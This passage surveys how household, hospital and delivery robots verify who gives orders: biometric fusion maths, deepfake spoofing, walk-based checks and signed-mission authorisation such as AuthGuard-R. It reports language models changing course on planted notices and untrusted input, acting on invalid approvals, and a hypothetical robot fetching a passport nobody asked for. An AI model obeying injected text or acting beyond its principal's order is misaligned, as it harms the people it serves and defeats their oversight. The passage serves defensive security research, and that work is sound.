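None of these laws specifically requires a robot to identify who is speaking to it. "Unauthorised access" could plausibly include a stranger's spoken order to open the door, but lawmakers mainly had logins and networks in mind, and a manufacturer could argue that a robot that obeys any voice is working as designed. Until a regulator or court decides, a robot could have a strong password on its app and still obey anyone who speaks to it through the intercom.

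The three robot safety standards that Ingold reviews leave a similar gap. ISO 13482, updated in 2025, covers personal-care robots but doesn't account for the AI models that now run them. ISO 25785-1 covers two-legged robots only in industrial workplaces, and IEC 62443 addresses the cybersecurity of networked industrial machines. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has no mandatory standard for AI-enabled home robots. Ingold proposes mandatory incident reports and stricter duties for robots that have arms or look after vulnerable people, but notes that current law doesn't make clear which agency would receive the reports.

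Privacy law can also conflict with identity checks. Illinois requires informed written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. But a household robot has to scan a guest's face to find out that she isn't the homeowner, and few guests will sign a consent form first. US rules on children's data require a parent's verifiable consent for passive collection from anyone under 13, yet a robot can't always tell a child's face from an adult's. Comparing faces on the device and discarding unmatched ones without storing them would reduce the risk, though the law may still require consent.

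### Identity for the robots themselves

Liang (2026), in *RaonSecure extends digital identity technology to robots and AI systems*, reports that the South Korean security company RaonSecure is leading a national project to develop digital identity and authorisation controls for robots and other autonomous machines.

A digital identity for a robot lets other systems check which robot it is and what it may do. A lift could admit a hospital's delivery robot and refuse an unknown one. If another robot told a household robot that "the study is open again", the household robot could at least confirm which robot had sent the message. Giving each robot its own credentials would also avoid the weakness in Unitree's shared keys.

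The robot would still have to identify the person in front of it. If a properly registered robot mistook the guest for the homeowner, the lock on the study would open for it, unless the robot also had to pass on evidence of who gave the order.

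## Prototypes that combine several proofs of identity

In the Meta breach, two-factor login protected accounts because resetting a password gave an intruder only one of the two things needed to log in. Researchers have built prototypes that give robots and drones similar protection, using codes, phones, faces, voices and ways of walking. How much a second check helps depends on the rule for combining the two results and on whether the same trick can defeat both checks.

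### What a second check does to the error rates

Suppose a household robot checks faces and voices. The face check accepts 2% of attackers and rejects the homeowner 3% of the time. The voice check accepts 1% of attackers and rejects her 2% of the time. The robot could require both checks or settle for either:

| Rule | Attackers accepted | Owner rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% | 1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 4.94% |
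| Either suffices | 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98% | 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06% |

Requiring both checks lets in one-fiftieth as many attackers as the voice check alone, but turns the homeowner away about once in 20 attempts. Accepting either check almost never turns her away, but lets in more attackers than the weaker check alone.

Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* uses the same formulas to show that adding a weak check to a strong one can increase the total number of errors. In its example, the weaker test errs once in 100 attempts and the stronger test once in 1,000, for both impostors and genuine users. Over 100,000 attempts by each group, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors, while combining the two tests produces 1,100 under either rule.

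That total gives equal weight to opening a safe for a thief and refusing to open it for its owner. If the robot required both tests, false acceptances would fall from 100 to 1, but false refusals would rise from 100 to 1,099. That might be a good trade-off for a safe and a bad one for a light switch. A designer can improve the trade-off by relaxing the weaker test until it rarely rejects the genuine person.

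These calculations assume that the two checks fail independently, but an attacker will try to make them fail together. One video of the homeowner contains both her face and her voice. If every attacker who fooled the voice check also fooled the face check, requiring both would let in 1% of attackers, the same as the voice check alone and fifty times the figure in the table.

The attacker may not need a video, since Jiang and colleagues generated voices from single photographs. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) reports that none of the detectors tested could reliably identify such voices. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* that voices cloned from very small samples easily got past commercial speaker verification. They recommend moving to multi-factor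 authentication.

Both checks may also reject the homeowner at the same time, for example at a noisy party in a dim room, so the "either" rule could refuse her much more often than 0.06% of the time.

### Adding up match scores

Many systems combine the two match scores and compare the result with a single threshold instead of making two separate decisions. This works well against impostors who present their own faces and fingers. In tests published in 2006, NIST found that combining a face with one fingerprint cut false refusals by 64% to 85% while the share of impostors accepted stayed at 1 in 10,000.

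But one very good fake can make up for a poor score on the other check. Say the homeowner typically scores 90 on each check, an ordinary impostor scores 20 on each, and the robot requires a total of 100. An impostor with a perfect copy of her face gets 90 + 20 = 110 and passes without imitating her voice.

Early studies of this problem assumed that every fake was that good. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, compared the assumption with results from actual fakes, including photographs, masks and fingerprints made from five materials. Most of the fakes scored somewhere between an ordinary impostor and the real person. The researchers therefore model a fake's score as a mixture:

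fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

α varies randomly between 0 and 1, with a higher average for better fakes. In the example, when α is 0.5, the false face scores 55 and the impostor's total is 75, which fails. When α is 0.9, the face scores 83 and the total is 103, which passes. Varying α lets a designer test a combining rule against fakes that nobody has made yet. A simple improvement here would be to require at least 50 on each check as well as the total of 100.

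### A code, a face and a voice for a delivery robot

*Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System* (Yang, Pasikhani and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for a robot to check that it is giving a parcel to the right customer. *An AI-driven Secure and Intelligent Robotic Delivery System* (Wang, Gope and Cheng) describes an earlier delivery robot that combined a PIN with biometrics. The newer scheme uses cryptography to produce a fresh code for each delivery.

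It involves a server at the company's collection point, the customer's own device and the robot. The customer says a six-character code aloud while the robot films her, so one short interaction supplies the code, her face and her voice. The whole process goes like this:

1. At registration, the customer's device and the server exchange signed messages and agree on a secret key. The device uses the key to encrypt pictures and recordings of the customer and sends them to the server.
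2. The server turns these into lists of numbers that describe her face and voice, then deletes the originals.
3. When a parcel arrives for her, the server and her device exchange signed messages again and agree on a new, long key.
4. The server picks random positions in this key and sends her device the encrypted list of positions. The characters at those positions form the code, which saves her from reading out the whole key.
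5. The server loads the key, the positions and her face and voice data onto the robot.
6. At her door, she says the code. The robot hands over the parcel only if the code, the face and the voice all match.

Since the robot carries everything it needs, it can make the check without an internet connection.

Yang and colleagues give a mathematical proof of the protocol's security and analyse it with ProVerif and Scyther, two programs that look for flaws in protocols. They assume an attacker who can read, change, delete and insert messages on the public network. According to their analysis, this attacker can't impersonate the customer or the server, reuse old messages, or work out which deliveries went to the same person. Stealing the current key wouldn't reveal earlier messages either.

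The result assumes that the customer's device and the server already have each other's genuine public keys, and that the connection between the server and the robot is secure. The second assumption is reasonable for a robot parked at a company's depot, but less safe for one kept in a family's house and connected through their Wi-Fi, as the flaw in Unitree's set-up process showed.

The proof also covers only the cryptography behind the code. It can't establish that the face at the door is real, and the published procedure includes no liveness check. An old recording of the customer would fail because it wouldn't contain the new code, but an attacker could use a cloned voice to say it. The scheme therefore relies heavily on the customer keeping control of her device.

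The researchers focused on another threat, small changes to an image or recording that mislead the recognition software. As a defence, they added a model that reconstructs the face and voice together before the comparison, which removes some of the changes. They tested it against five standard attack methods, using 40 people from a public collection of faces and voices, none of whom were in the training data. Depending on the attack method, the equal error rate was 20.2% to 37.7% without the defence and 10.6% to 16.4% with it.

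That is a substantial improvement, but at the last of those rates the software would still get about one decision in six wrong. The attacker in these tests had access only to the recognition model, and one who could also study the defence might do better.

The checks take little energy or time. On a small TurtleBot3 robot with a Raspberry Pi computer, each check used 2.28 joules, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in a quarter of a second. Agreeing on a key took 0.458 seconds, and signing a message took 0.053 seconds. Yang and colleagues report no trial in which customers and impostors approached the robot, so the combined error rate of the three checks is unknown.

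### SyncGait and the way people walk

A delivery drone has to recognise its customer from farther away, because it may be carrying something valuable and people have shot drones down. *SyncGait* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recognises the customer as they walk towards the drone with a phone in one hand.

The drone films the customer and tracks the movement of the hand holding the phone, while the phone's motion sensors record how it swings and turns. Two checks must then succeed. The first compares the movement in the video with the phone's recording to establish that the person on camera is holding that phone. The second compares the phone's recording with a stored profile of its owner's walk.

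The phone also compares the drone's video with its own recording. This protects a customer sending a parcel from handing it to a thief's drone.

Ling and colleagues recruited 31 people aged 22 to 45, using recordings from 11 to develop the system and from the other 20 to measure its overall performance. At 18 metres, with 4.5 seconds of walking, the system was 99.84% accurate and had an equal error rate of 0.09%. In a park with many pedestrians and obstructions, its accuracy, averaged over genuine users and impostors, was still 98.01%.

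The researchers then tested attacks. In a relay attack, the attacker secretly passes signals between the real customer's phone and the drone while standing in the customer's place. In a hijacking attack, the attacker has the phone itself or control of its software. An attacker can add an imitation of the customer's walk to either. The table gives the share of attempts that each check accepted:

| Attack | Phone matches video | Walk matches owner | Both |
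|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.78% | 99.93% | 0.78% |
| Hijacked phone | 99.73% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Relay with imitation | 0.80% | 99.94% | 0.80% |
| Hijacked phone with imitation | 99.75% | 0.82% | 0.82% |

The walk check and the movement check each stop an attack that almost completely defeats the other. In a relay attack, the real customer is still carrying the phone, so the walk matches, but the phone's movement doesn't match the person the drone is filming. When an attacker is carrying a hijacked phone, its movement matches the person being filmed, but the walk isn't the customer's.

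This also shows that multiplying ordinary error rates can be very misleading. Without these attacks, the two checks had equal error rates of 0.54% and 0.26%, which multiply to 0.0014%. Relay attacks succeeded more than 500 times as often, because one of the checks no longer provided any protection. To get a realistic estimate, a designer has to measure both checks against the same attack.

The results on imitation are encouraging but come from only six pairs of people. G2Auth, an earlier system in which customers waved their phones at the drone, accepted trained imitators up to 26% of the time. Ling and colleagues give a slightly higher figure in their text for imitation with a hijacked phone, 0.98%, but both figures are low.

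They left out robots that imitate a person's walk, partly because a suitable robot cost up to $14,990 and reacted too slowly. Unitree's R1 humanoid now costs about a third of that, so cost is a weaker reason to leave them out.

The comparison with face recognition is harder to interpret. Ling and colleagues report that face recognition's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of genuine users accepted and the share of impostors rejected) fell to 4.97% at 18 metres, even though a system that rejected everyone would score 50%.

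A household robot could use SyncGait's first check to fill a gap in Apple's HomeView, which looks for the homeowner's phone on the network but doesn't establish who is holding it. If the robot saw her cross the room while her phone recorded the same movement, it would have good evidence that the phone was in her hand. But 4.5 seconds of walking at a normal pace covers about six metres, which is longer than many kitchens, and shorter recordings made the movement check less accurate. At home, she may well have left the phone on a table.

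### More proof for riskier orders

If a robot required several proofs of identity for every request, people would soon stop using it or turn the checks off. Risk-based authentication requires more proof only when a mistake would do more harm or something about the request is unusual. In an example from Ganmati and colleagues, a service accepts a face and a PIN from a familiar device but requires a smart card or a one-time code if the login comes from a new region.

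In the household, the rules might look like this:

| Order | Proof required |
|---|---|
| Play music or switch on a lamp | None |
| Order more milk | Face or voice |
| Open the front door | Face and voice |
| Open the safe | Face, voice and an approval on the homeowner's phone |

Take the error rates from the beginning of this section and suppose that the homeowner gives 40 orders a day. If every order required both the face and the voice check, the robot would wrongly refuse her about twice a day. If 30 orders needed no proof, eight needed either check and two needed both, the rate would be:

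(8 × 0.0006) + (2 × 0.0494) = 0.10 refusals a day

That is about one every ten days. But the saving depends on the robot judging risk correctly, and a request that sounds harmless, such as "Bring me the blue folder," is risky if the folder contains the homeowner's passport.

Asking for approval on a phone can also fail because people get tired of being asked. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker broke into Uber in 2022 by using a contractor's stolen password and triggering approval requests until the contractor accepted one. A homeowner whose robot often asks for approval could get used to tapping "yes" without looking. The request should at least name the order, and the robot should stop sending requests after a few refusals.

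### Checking again during a task

A successful check shows only who was there at the time. If the homeowner proves her identity, tells the robot to sort the papers in her study and goes out, a guest might walk in and give it more instructions. Continuous authentication repeats the check in the background to detect when a different person is present.

Continuous authentication on phones and computers usually means monitoring how somebody types, moves or touches the screen. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) found continuous biometric checks in 26.2% of the systems it covered. Some systems require another proof of identity when behaviour departs from the usual pattern. In *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, Mattukat and Lichter (2026) class continuous checks of behaviour as a supplement to an ordinary login. The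 system has to learn how a person behaves before it can recognise them, so a new robot couldn't rely on this method at first.

Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. If a robot checked once a minute and wrongly rejected the homeowner 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour would be:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%

This treats the errors as independent, but they would tend to cluster, for instance whenever she turned her back. The robot could respond to a failed check by pausing anything sensitive and asking for her phone, while it kept dusting. It could also check at moments that matter, such as when a new voice gives an order or before it opens a drawer, instead of once a minute.

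### Limiting what a doubtful user can do

Asking for more proof of identity is sometimes impractical. Alnour and colleagues consider a doctor who logs in from an ambulance with only a smart card, over an unsecured network. Asking for another factor could delay treatment, and it wouldn't prevent someone from taking over the session after the login. They propose limiting the session so that the doctor keeps access to the patient's profile, tests and care plan, but can't use less urgent functions such as managing appointments and printing reports.

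The reasoning rests on a simple formula:

risk = likelihood of a successful attack × harm it could do

If a robot has identified someone as the homeowner from her phone alone, there might be a 4% chance that the person is an impostor, who could do 100 units of harm. The risk, calculated as probability times harm, is 4 units. If the robot keeps the safe and the medicine cabinet locked, the possible harm might fall to 25 units and the risk to 1. A further identity check that stopped three-quarters of impostors would reduce the risk by the same amount, but the homeowner might not be able to complete it.

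The restrictions also affect the real user, because the system can't tell an impostor's session from a genuine one. Alnour and colleagues therefore sort functions into essential, useful and optional, and assign each restriction a penalty. A program then lists the combinations with the lowest penalty for a given level of risk, and an administrator chooses among them. In six scenarios from hospitals and industrial control, this method balanced risk and lost function better than restricting access by job role, and in five of them it also did better than rules based on the user's attributes and circumstances.

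These results are calculations from estimated likelihoods and harms, and nobody tested them by attacking a working system. A family also has no security administrator, so the manufacturer would have to choose sensible defaults.

### Objections and the designers' replies

Each extra proof a robot requires is another thing the user can lose. If the homeowner loses her phone, a robot that requires it will refuse her until she replaces it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require providers to cancel a lost or stolen device as soon as the user reports it. This stops a thief from using the device, but the owner still needs a recovery method to get back in.

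A recovery method works like the "either" rule, because an attacker can choose it instead of the normal login. If the normal login accepts 0.02% of attackers and recovery questions accept 5%, the two together accept about 5%. A second registered phone or a code sealed in an envelope would be safer than recovery questions.

Some people can't use certain checks. The delivery robot requires its customer to speak, and SyncGait requires her to walk while holding a phone. Someone who has had a stroke may be unable to do either. SyncGait's study also included nobody over 45. NIST requires providers to always offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. A phone and a PIN might work if the person can operate them. If the alternative is weaker, attackers will choose it too, so disabled users need one that is as strong as the normal method.

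A weekend guest won't want to spend the first evening enrolling her face and voice, and she doesn't need to if she only wants music or a glass of water. For more sensitive requests, the homeowner could register the guest's phone number and have the robot send it a one-time code. For systems with many users who may not have registered, Mattukat and Lichter recommend codes sent through a channel people already have. NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as a less secure option that organisations may use only with extra precautions. Such a code may be enough to let a guest open the garden gate, but probably not the medicine cabinet.

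In an emergency, even a ten-second check may take too long. Standards for industrial robots suggest having different rules for stopping a robot and restarting it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) includes among its criteria that operators can always intervene and are never "locked out". *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) says that a human operator must authorise a restart after an emergency stop. A household robot could likewise let anyone stop it but require proof of identity before it resumes. When a guest needs the robot to act in an emergency rather than stop, the limits that Alnour and colleagues propose would be more useful.

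Stored biometrics worry people because nobody can change their face after a leak. Yang and colleagues delete the original pictures and recordings and keep only encrypted descriptions on the robot, so a thief who stole it wouldn't get the pictures. But the company's server still holds descriptions of every customer's face and voice, which makes it a valuable target. NIST prefers comparison on the user's device for this reason, and Mattukat and Lichter advise against using biometrics for remote authentication at all. SyncGait does better because the phone checks the walk. A household robot could keep its face and voice data on board, or let the homeowner's phone do the comparison and report the result in a signed message.

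The biometrics wouldn't be secret even if the data were kept secure. NIST points out that anyone can photograph a face, which is one reason it requires a physical device as well.

None of these designs protects well against coercion. If a burglar forces the homeowner to open the safe, her face, voice, phone and walk are all genuine, so every check succeeds. Ling and colleagues consider relays, hijacked phones and imitation, and Alnour and colleagues consider impersonation, replayed credentials and stolen sessions, but neither group considers a real user acting under threat. Requiring explicit approval doesn't help, because the burglar can force her to give it.

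A delay before the safe opens, or a limit on what one person can order, would reduce what the burglar could take. Some burglar alarms accept a second PIN that appears to switch them off but silently calls for help, and a robot could do the same. The second PIN would be much less useful against an abusive partner who had set up the robot and knew both PINs.

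## Prototypes that bind each action to a signed order

Even a perfect identity check doesn't show that the person ordered what the robot does next. Suppose the homeowner passes the face, voice and phone checks and asks for the blue folder from her study. The robot's language model reads a note on the desk and decides to bring her passport as well, though she never asked for it.

Some newer prototypes therefore check the action as well as the speaker. Before the robot moves, a program outside the language model checks whether an authenticated principal approved that action. Tsai and colleagues' embodied instruction hierarchy also uses an outside check, but these prototypes add an approval that software can verify mathematically.

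### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a number that the homeowner's phone calculates from the exact text of an order and a secret key stored on the phone. The robot has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. If anyone changes the order after she signs it, for example by replacing "study" with "safe", the check fails. The robot can therefore accept an order that arrived over an insecure network, as long as the signature is valid.

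Somebody could still copy a signed order and send it again later. To prevent this, designers include an expiry time and a unique number in the order before the phone signs it, and the robot refuses any number it has already used. The secret key must also stay on one device, which is why the keys Unitree built into many robots proved little about who sent an order.

Signed requests are still rare. *HDP* (2026), a paper on recording who authorised an agent's task, cites a 2025 index in which only one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests.

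### AuthGuard-R and a hospital delivery

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, present a prototype for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model may propose any action but can't give itself permission for one. In their main example, a hospital robot has to carry a package of medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The process works like this:

1. A member of staff makes the request in ordinary language. Software turns it into a structured mission that names the robot, the package, the permitted actions and places, any limits such as speed, and the expiry time. If something important is unclear, the software asks.
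2. The member of staff reads the structured mission and signs it. The original sentence now serves only as an explanation.
3. The language model plans the delivery, using the request and whatever the robot sees and hears.
4. Other software converts each planned step into a standard form that lists the action, object, destination and tool. A step with a missing or ambiguous entry goes no further.
5. The authorisation check verifies the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity. It confirms that the mission is still active, then tests whether the step falls within it.
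6. A separate safety check looks for dangers such as collisions.
7. The robot acts only if both checks accept the step. The software logs the authorisation decision either way.

The authorisation rule is:

a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

Here *a* is the proposed action, *M* is the signed mission, *s* is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and *t* is the time. Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission permits in that state at that time, and the robot may carry out an action only if it belongs to the set. If the robot is in the corridor with the package, the rule gives these results:

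| Time | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Go to Station 101 | Allowed |
| 14:10 | Go to Station 103 | Refused, because the mission names another station |
| 14:10 | Record a video | Refused, because the mission doesn't permit recording |
| 14:35 | Go to Station 101 | Refused, because the mission has expired |

A robot that was five minutes late would therefore need a new signature to finish the delivery. To keep it from being stranded, the hospital can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as moving to a marked safe place or asking for help.

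Suppose the robot's camera picks up a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, and the route to Station 103 is safe, so a safety check alone would accept the change. AuthGuard-R blocks it until someone with authority signs a new mission.

It does this by attaching a provenance label to each piece of information. A policy then limits what information from each source may affect:

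| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change ordinary missions |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted state sensors | Update facts such as the robot's position |
| Text seen by the camera | Describe the surroundings |
| Speech in the room | Count as an unconfirmed observation |
| Retrieved documents | Provide information, unless separately authenticated |
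| Language model | Propose actions |

Each entry in a message has its own label. The model's input may contain the signed destination, the words on a notice and an explanation the model wrote earlier, but only the signed destination counts. A label doesn't show whether the information is true.

Riskier actions can require more signatures. Entering a restricted area might need a supervisor's approval as well as the operator's, and the supervisor's approval should cover only that area.

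The log makes tampering detectable by linking its entries. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Somebody could still replace the entire log, so AuthGuard-R periodically signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service.

### Testing AuthGuard-R

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker must forge a signature or find two missions with the same hash to get an action outside the mission past the authorisation check. They assume that the checking software is correct and that the attacker doesn't have the operator's key.

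They first tested 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorised, along with seven legitimate ones. The safety check alone accepted all 18. With the authorisation check added, the system refused the 11 unauthorised actions and accepted the seven legitimate ones.

The main trial used two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, and consisted of 240 attempts to change a signed mission through untrusted input. None of the attempts involved a request for a physically dangerous action. The models produced an unauthorised action in 109 attempts, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109.

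The check compares each action with what the mission permits, so it should reject anything outside the mission unless the software has a bug. Its success in these tests therefore doesn't mean that the system would stop every attack in a hospital. The comparison between models is more informative, because Claude deviated in 23 of 120 attempts and Qwen in 86, but the system accepted no unauthorised action from either. So a manufacturer could change the model without relying on the new one to resist such attacks.

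A more realistic weakness appeared in an early run, when the check accepted an unwanted return to base. The check had enforced the mission as written, but the mission mistakenly left out the condition that the battery had to be low. After the researchers added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the system would block ordinary work. If it wrongly refused one legitimate action in three, it would still accept all seven about 6% of the time. The trial also used no real or simulated robot. Chepuri and Srivastava have yet to test the system with ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, so the results don't show how often a real robot would confuse two rooms or packages.

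### Permissions in existing agent software

Popular tools for building software agents mostly leave authorisation to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared three of them (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, with eight requirements. Among other things, a system should:

- trace every permission to a human;
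- only narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another;
- make a stolen credential useless to anyone else;
- let people revoke permissions promptly;
- make authorisation decisions outside the language model.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP provided short-lived credentials and partly met several other requirements. The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, because the researchers ran it with a scripted agent. They only inspected the code for CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are not presented as authorisation systems, and developers can add one.

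Narrowing permissions would matter at home too. If the homeowner's robot passes a request for milk to a shopping agent, that agent should be able to buy milk but not change her delivery address. Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that gives each agent permission only for its own task. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could carry out an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions. When agents shared one broad credential, a compromised agent could carry out all 8,100.

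Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, too little to justify leaving it out. The program also rejected 200,000 forged credentials, but random forgeries of a cryptographic code would almost never work. A stolen credential did work when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to. The researchers did not test the program with a live language model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

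### Approval by several key holders

If one signature is enough to open a safe, a thief needs only one key. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, study rules that require several people to approve an action. They define the authority cut as the smallest number of key holders an attacker must compromise to get a false claim approved:

κ(x) = the smallest |Q| among the groups Q that may approve action x

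The cut is 1 if one person can approve the action and 2 if any two of three people must agree. Suppose opening the safe needs approval from any two of the homeowner, her husband and her sister. A thief who has only the homeowner's phone can't open it. But the calculation holds only if each person controls their key independently. If the couple's unlocked phones are both on the kitchen table, the thief can take them and open the safe.

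Requiring two approvals also causes delays. If the homeowner wants to open the safe and each of the other two is independently unreachable 30% of the time, she can't get a second approval 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

The researchers tested language models on simulated tasks such as paying an expense claim. When the approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super sent a request to carry out the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. A program checked each approval before the action could happen, so no invalid request succeeded.

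Valid approvals caused different problems. In one experiment, when the underlying claim was false, authenticated approval made Claude and Nemotron choose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so approval made the models more willing to act without helping them tell true claims from false ones. In another experiment, under a two-of-three rule, Claude acted in only 0.8% of the cases where the action was justified. Zhu and colleagues suggest that requiring several approvals may make a system less useful.

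### HDP-P and actions that cannot be undone

Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), a draft specification for robots and other physical machines, bases the required approval on whether an action can be reversed. A person signs a token that specifies the permitted actions, the robot's hardware, forbidden zones, and limits on force and speed. The token also contains a hash of the robot's AI model, so the robot rejects the token if somebody has altered the model.

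| Class | Meaning | Example | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor | Basic token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Opening a door | Token for physical actions |
| 2 | Not normally reversible | Cutting material | The same token, plus confirmation just before the action |
| 3 | Irreversible and possibly harmful | Making a surgical incision | Explicit permission in the token, plus confirmation by a second person |

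If a required confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the robot must stop safely instead of going ahead. Emergency stops work independently of the tokens.

These classes don't fit a home very well. Opening a door is in Class 1 because the robot can close it again, but closing the door won't undo a burglary if a thief has already come in. The specification requires software to classify each action according to the robot's actual surroundings, so opening a front door to a stranger could go into a higher class, but only if the robot recognises the stranger as a risk. Helixar Labs has asked for comments on whether to define the classes centrally or separately for fields such as surgery and car-making.

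The company has released software, also called *HDP-P*, that checks the signature, class, zone, force and speed before a command reaches a motor. The company acknowledges that its examples of accidents the system would prevent are hypothetical.

A more basic problem is that HDP-P builds on the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP). The latest HDP draft, dated 6 October, forbids services from using an HDP token to decide whether to allow an action (Dalugoda, 2026, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*). The token is only a record for people who investigate afterwards. Dalugoda argues that adding a second access check alongside a system's own gives attackers another target and can cause refusals that the original system wasn't designed to handle.

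HDP-P dates from March and relies on its token to allow or block actions. Its developers will have to change it or separate it from the current HDP draft. Dalugoda also warns that even a valid HDP record doesn't prove that an action took place, that the record is complete, or that the human authorised a particular action.

### Robots that learn new skills

A robot may learn to do things that nobody considered when the owner set its permissions. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot be free to improve its skills but gain new authority only through a change that its operator signs.

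At the start, the operator fixes a list of the robot's purpose, permissions and prohibitions. A hash of this list serves as the robot's identity. Learning a better way to hold a glass doesn't change the hash. But if the robot learns a skill that requires entering the study, the operator must sign a change to the list, which produces a new hash and leaves a record.

To enforce this, software must check what an action does, not just what it is called, since a skill called "tidy" might include opening the homeowner's desk. The researchers tried 32 ways of disguising forbidden actions. A check based on names allowed 75%, and two checks that looked at more of the action's text allowed 50% and 25%. A program that tracked what each action affected as it ran allowed none.

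That test involved software with a limited set of actions, and no program can predict the effects of every possible action. The physical effects of a robot's actions would be harder to track, because the same arm movement might put a cup on a table or knock over a vase.

Training the robot's model to respect its limits did not seem a good substitute. When the researchers taught small language models a specific prohibition, the models mostly became more cautious in general. Qin and colleagues, who built several of the systems they describe, know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole working life under these rules.

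### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not that its owner did. A child with her mother's unlocked phone can produce a valid signature, unless the phone requires a fingerprint for every approval. Like the other identity checks, signatures offer little protection against coercion or an abusive partner who set up the robot.

The signed order may also be mistaken or unwise. If a nurse signs a mission with the wrong station, AuthGuard-R will enforce it. A homeowner might give the robot access to every room to save time, and the signature would then offer little protection against an order to enter her study. Chepuri and Srivastava want the software to highlight permissions that affect privacy or physical safety before anyone signs, but their trial didn't test whether people would notice mistakes.

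A signature also can't show that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. If its positioning software reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the authorisation check may approve an action in the wrong room.

Encrypting and authenticating the robot's messages doesn't solve this problem. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed on a real robot arm that malicious software already running on the arm's computer could falsify readings before the communication system protected them. The system then authenticated the false readings as if they were real.

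Shen and colleagues propose signing each measurement at the sensor. A secure chip would add a number that goes up with every reading, then sign both. Software elsewhere on the robot could not change the reading or pass off an old one as new without detection. The researchers have not tested this defence.

Signing at the sensor should help against injection attacks but not against presentation attacks, because a camera pointed at a mask of the homeowner's face will produce a correctly signed picture of the mask.

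### Spoken requests at home

Signed missions suit a hospital because its deliveries are planned and its packages and rooms have names. At home, people say things like "put that over there", and the robot would have to work out which object and place they meant before anyone could sign the order.

AuthGuard-R treats speech in the room as untrusted by default, so a spoken request would need separate authentication. The robot could send its interpretation to the homeowner's phone for approval. But if she gave 40 orders a day and each approval took ten seconds, she would spend almost seven minutes a day approving them. To keep signing from becoming a formality, Qin and colleagues suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits the operator has already accepted.

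The homeowner could instead sign a standing mission once a month. It might let anyone in the house ask for music, water or help with tidying the living room. The robot wouldn't need to know who was speaking, because everyone would have the same permission. Opening the safe or the medicine cabinet would still require a separate approval on her phone. If four of the 40 orders needed this approval, she would spend about 40 seconds a day on them.

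Some requests would still depend on who was speaking. If the standing mission let the homeowner into the study but not the guest, the robot would again have to recognise faces or voices, which is prone to error. It would also have to recognise objects correctly. A signed list of every object it may fetch would soon be out of date.

Temporary permissions may be the most useful part of the idea for a family. The homeowner could sign a mission that lets the guest's phone unlock the garden gate until Sunday evening, and the permission would then expire without anyone having to revoke it.

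A resident who doesn't use a phone would need another way to approve orders. An elderly man might have his own key on a card or a bedside button. His daughter could set this up, but the robot should accept his approval without asking for hers.
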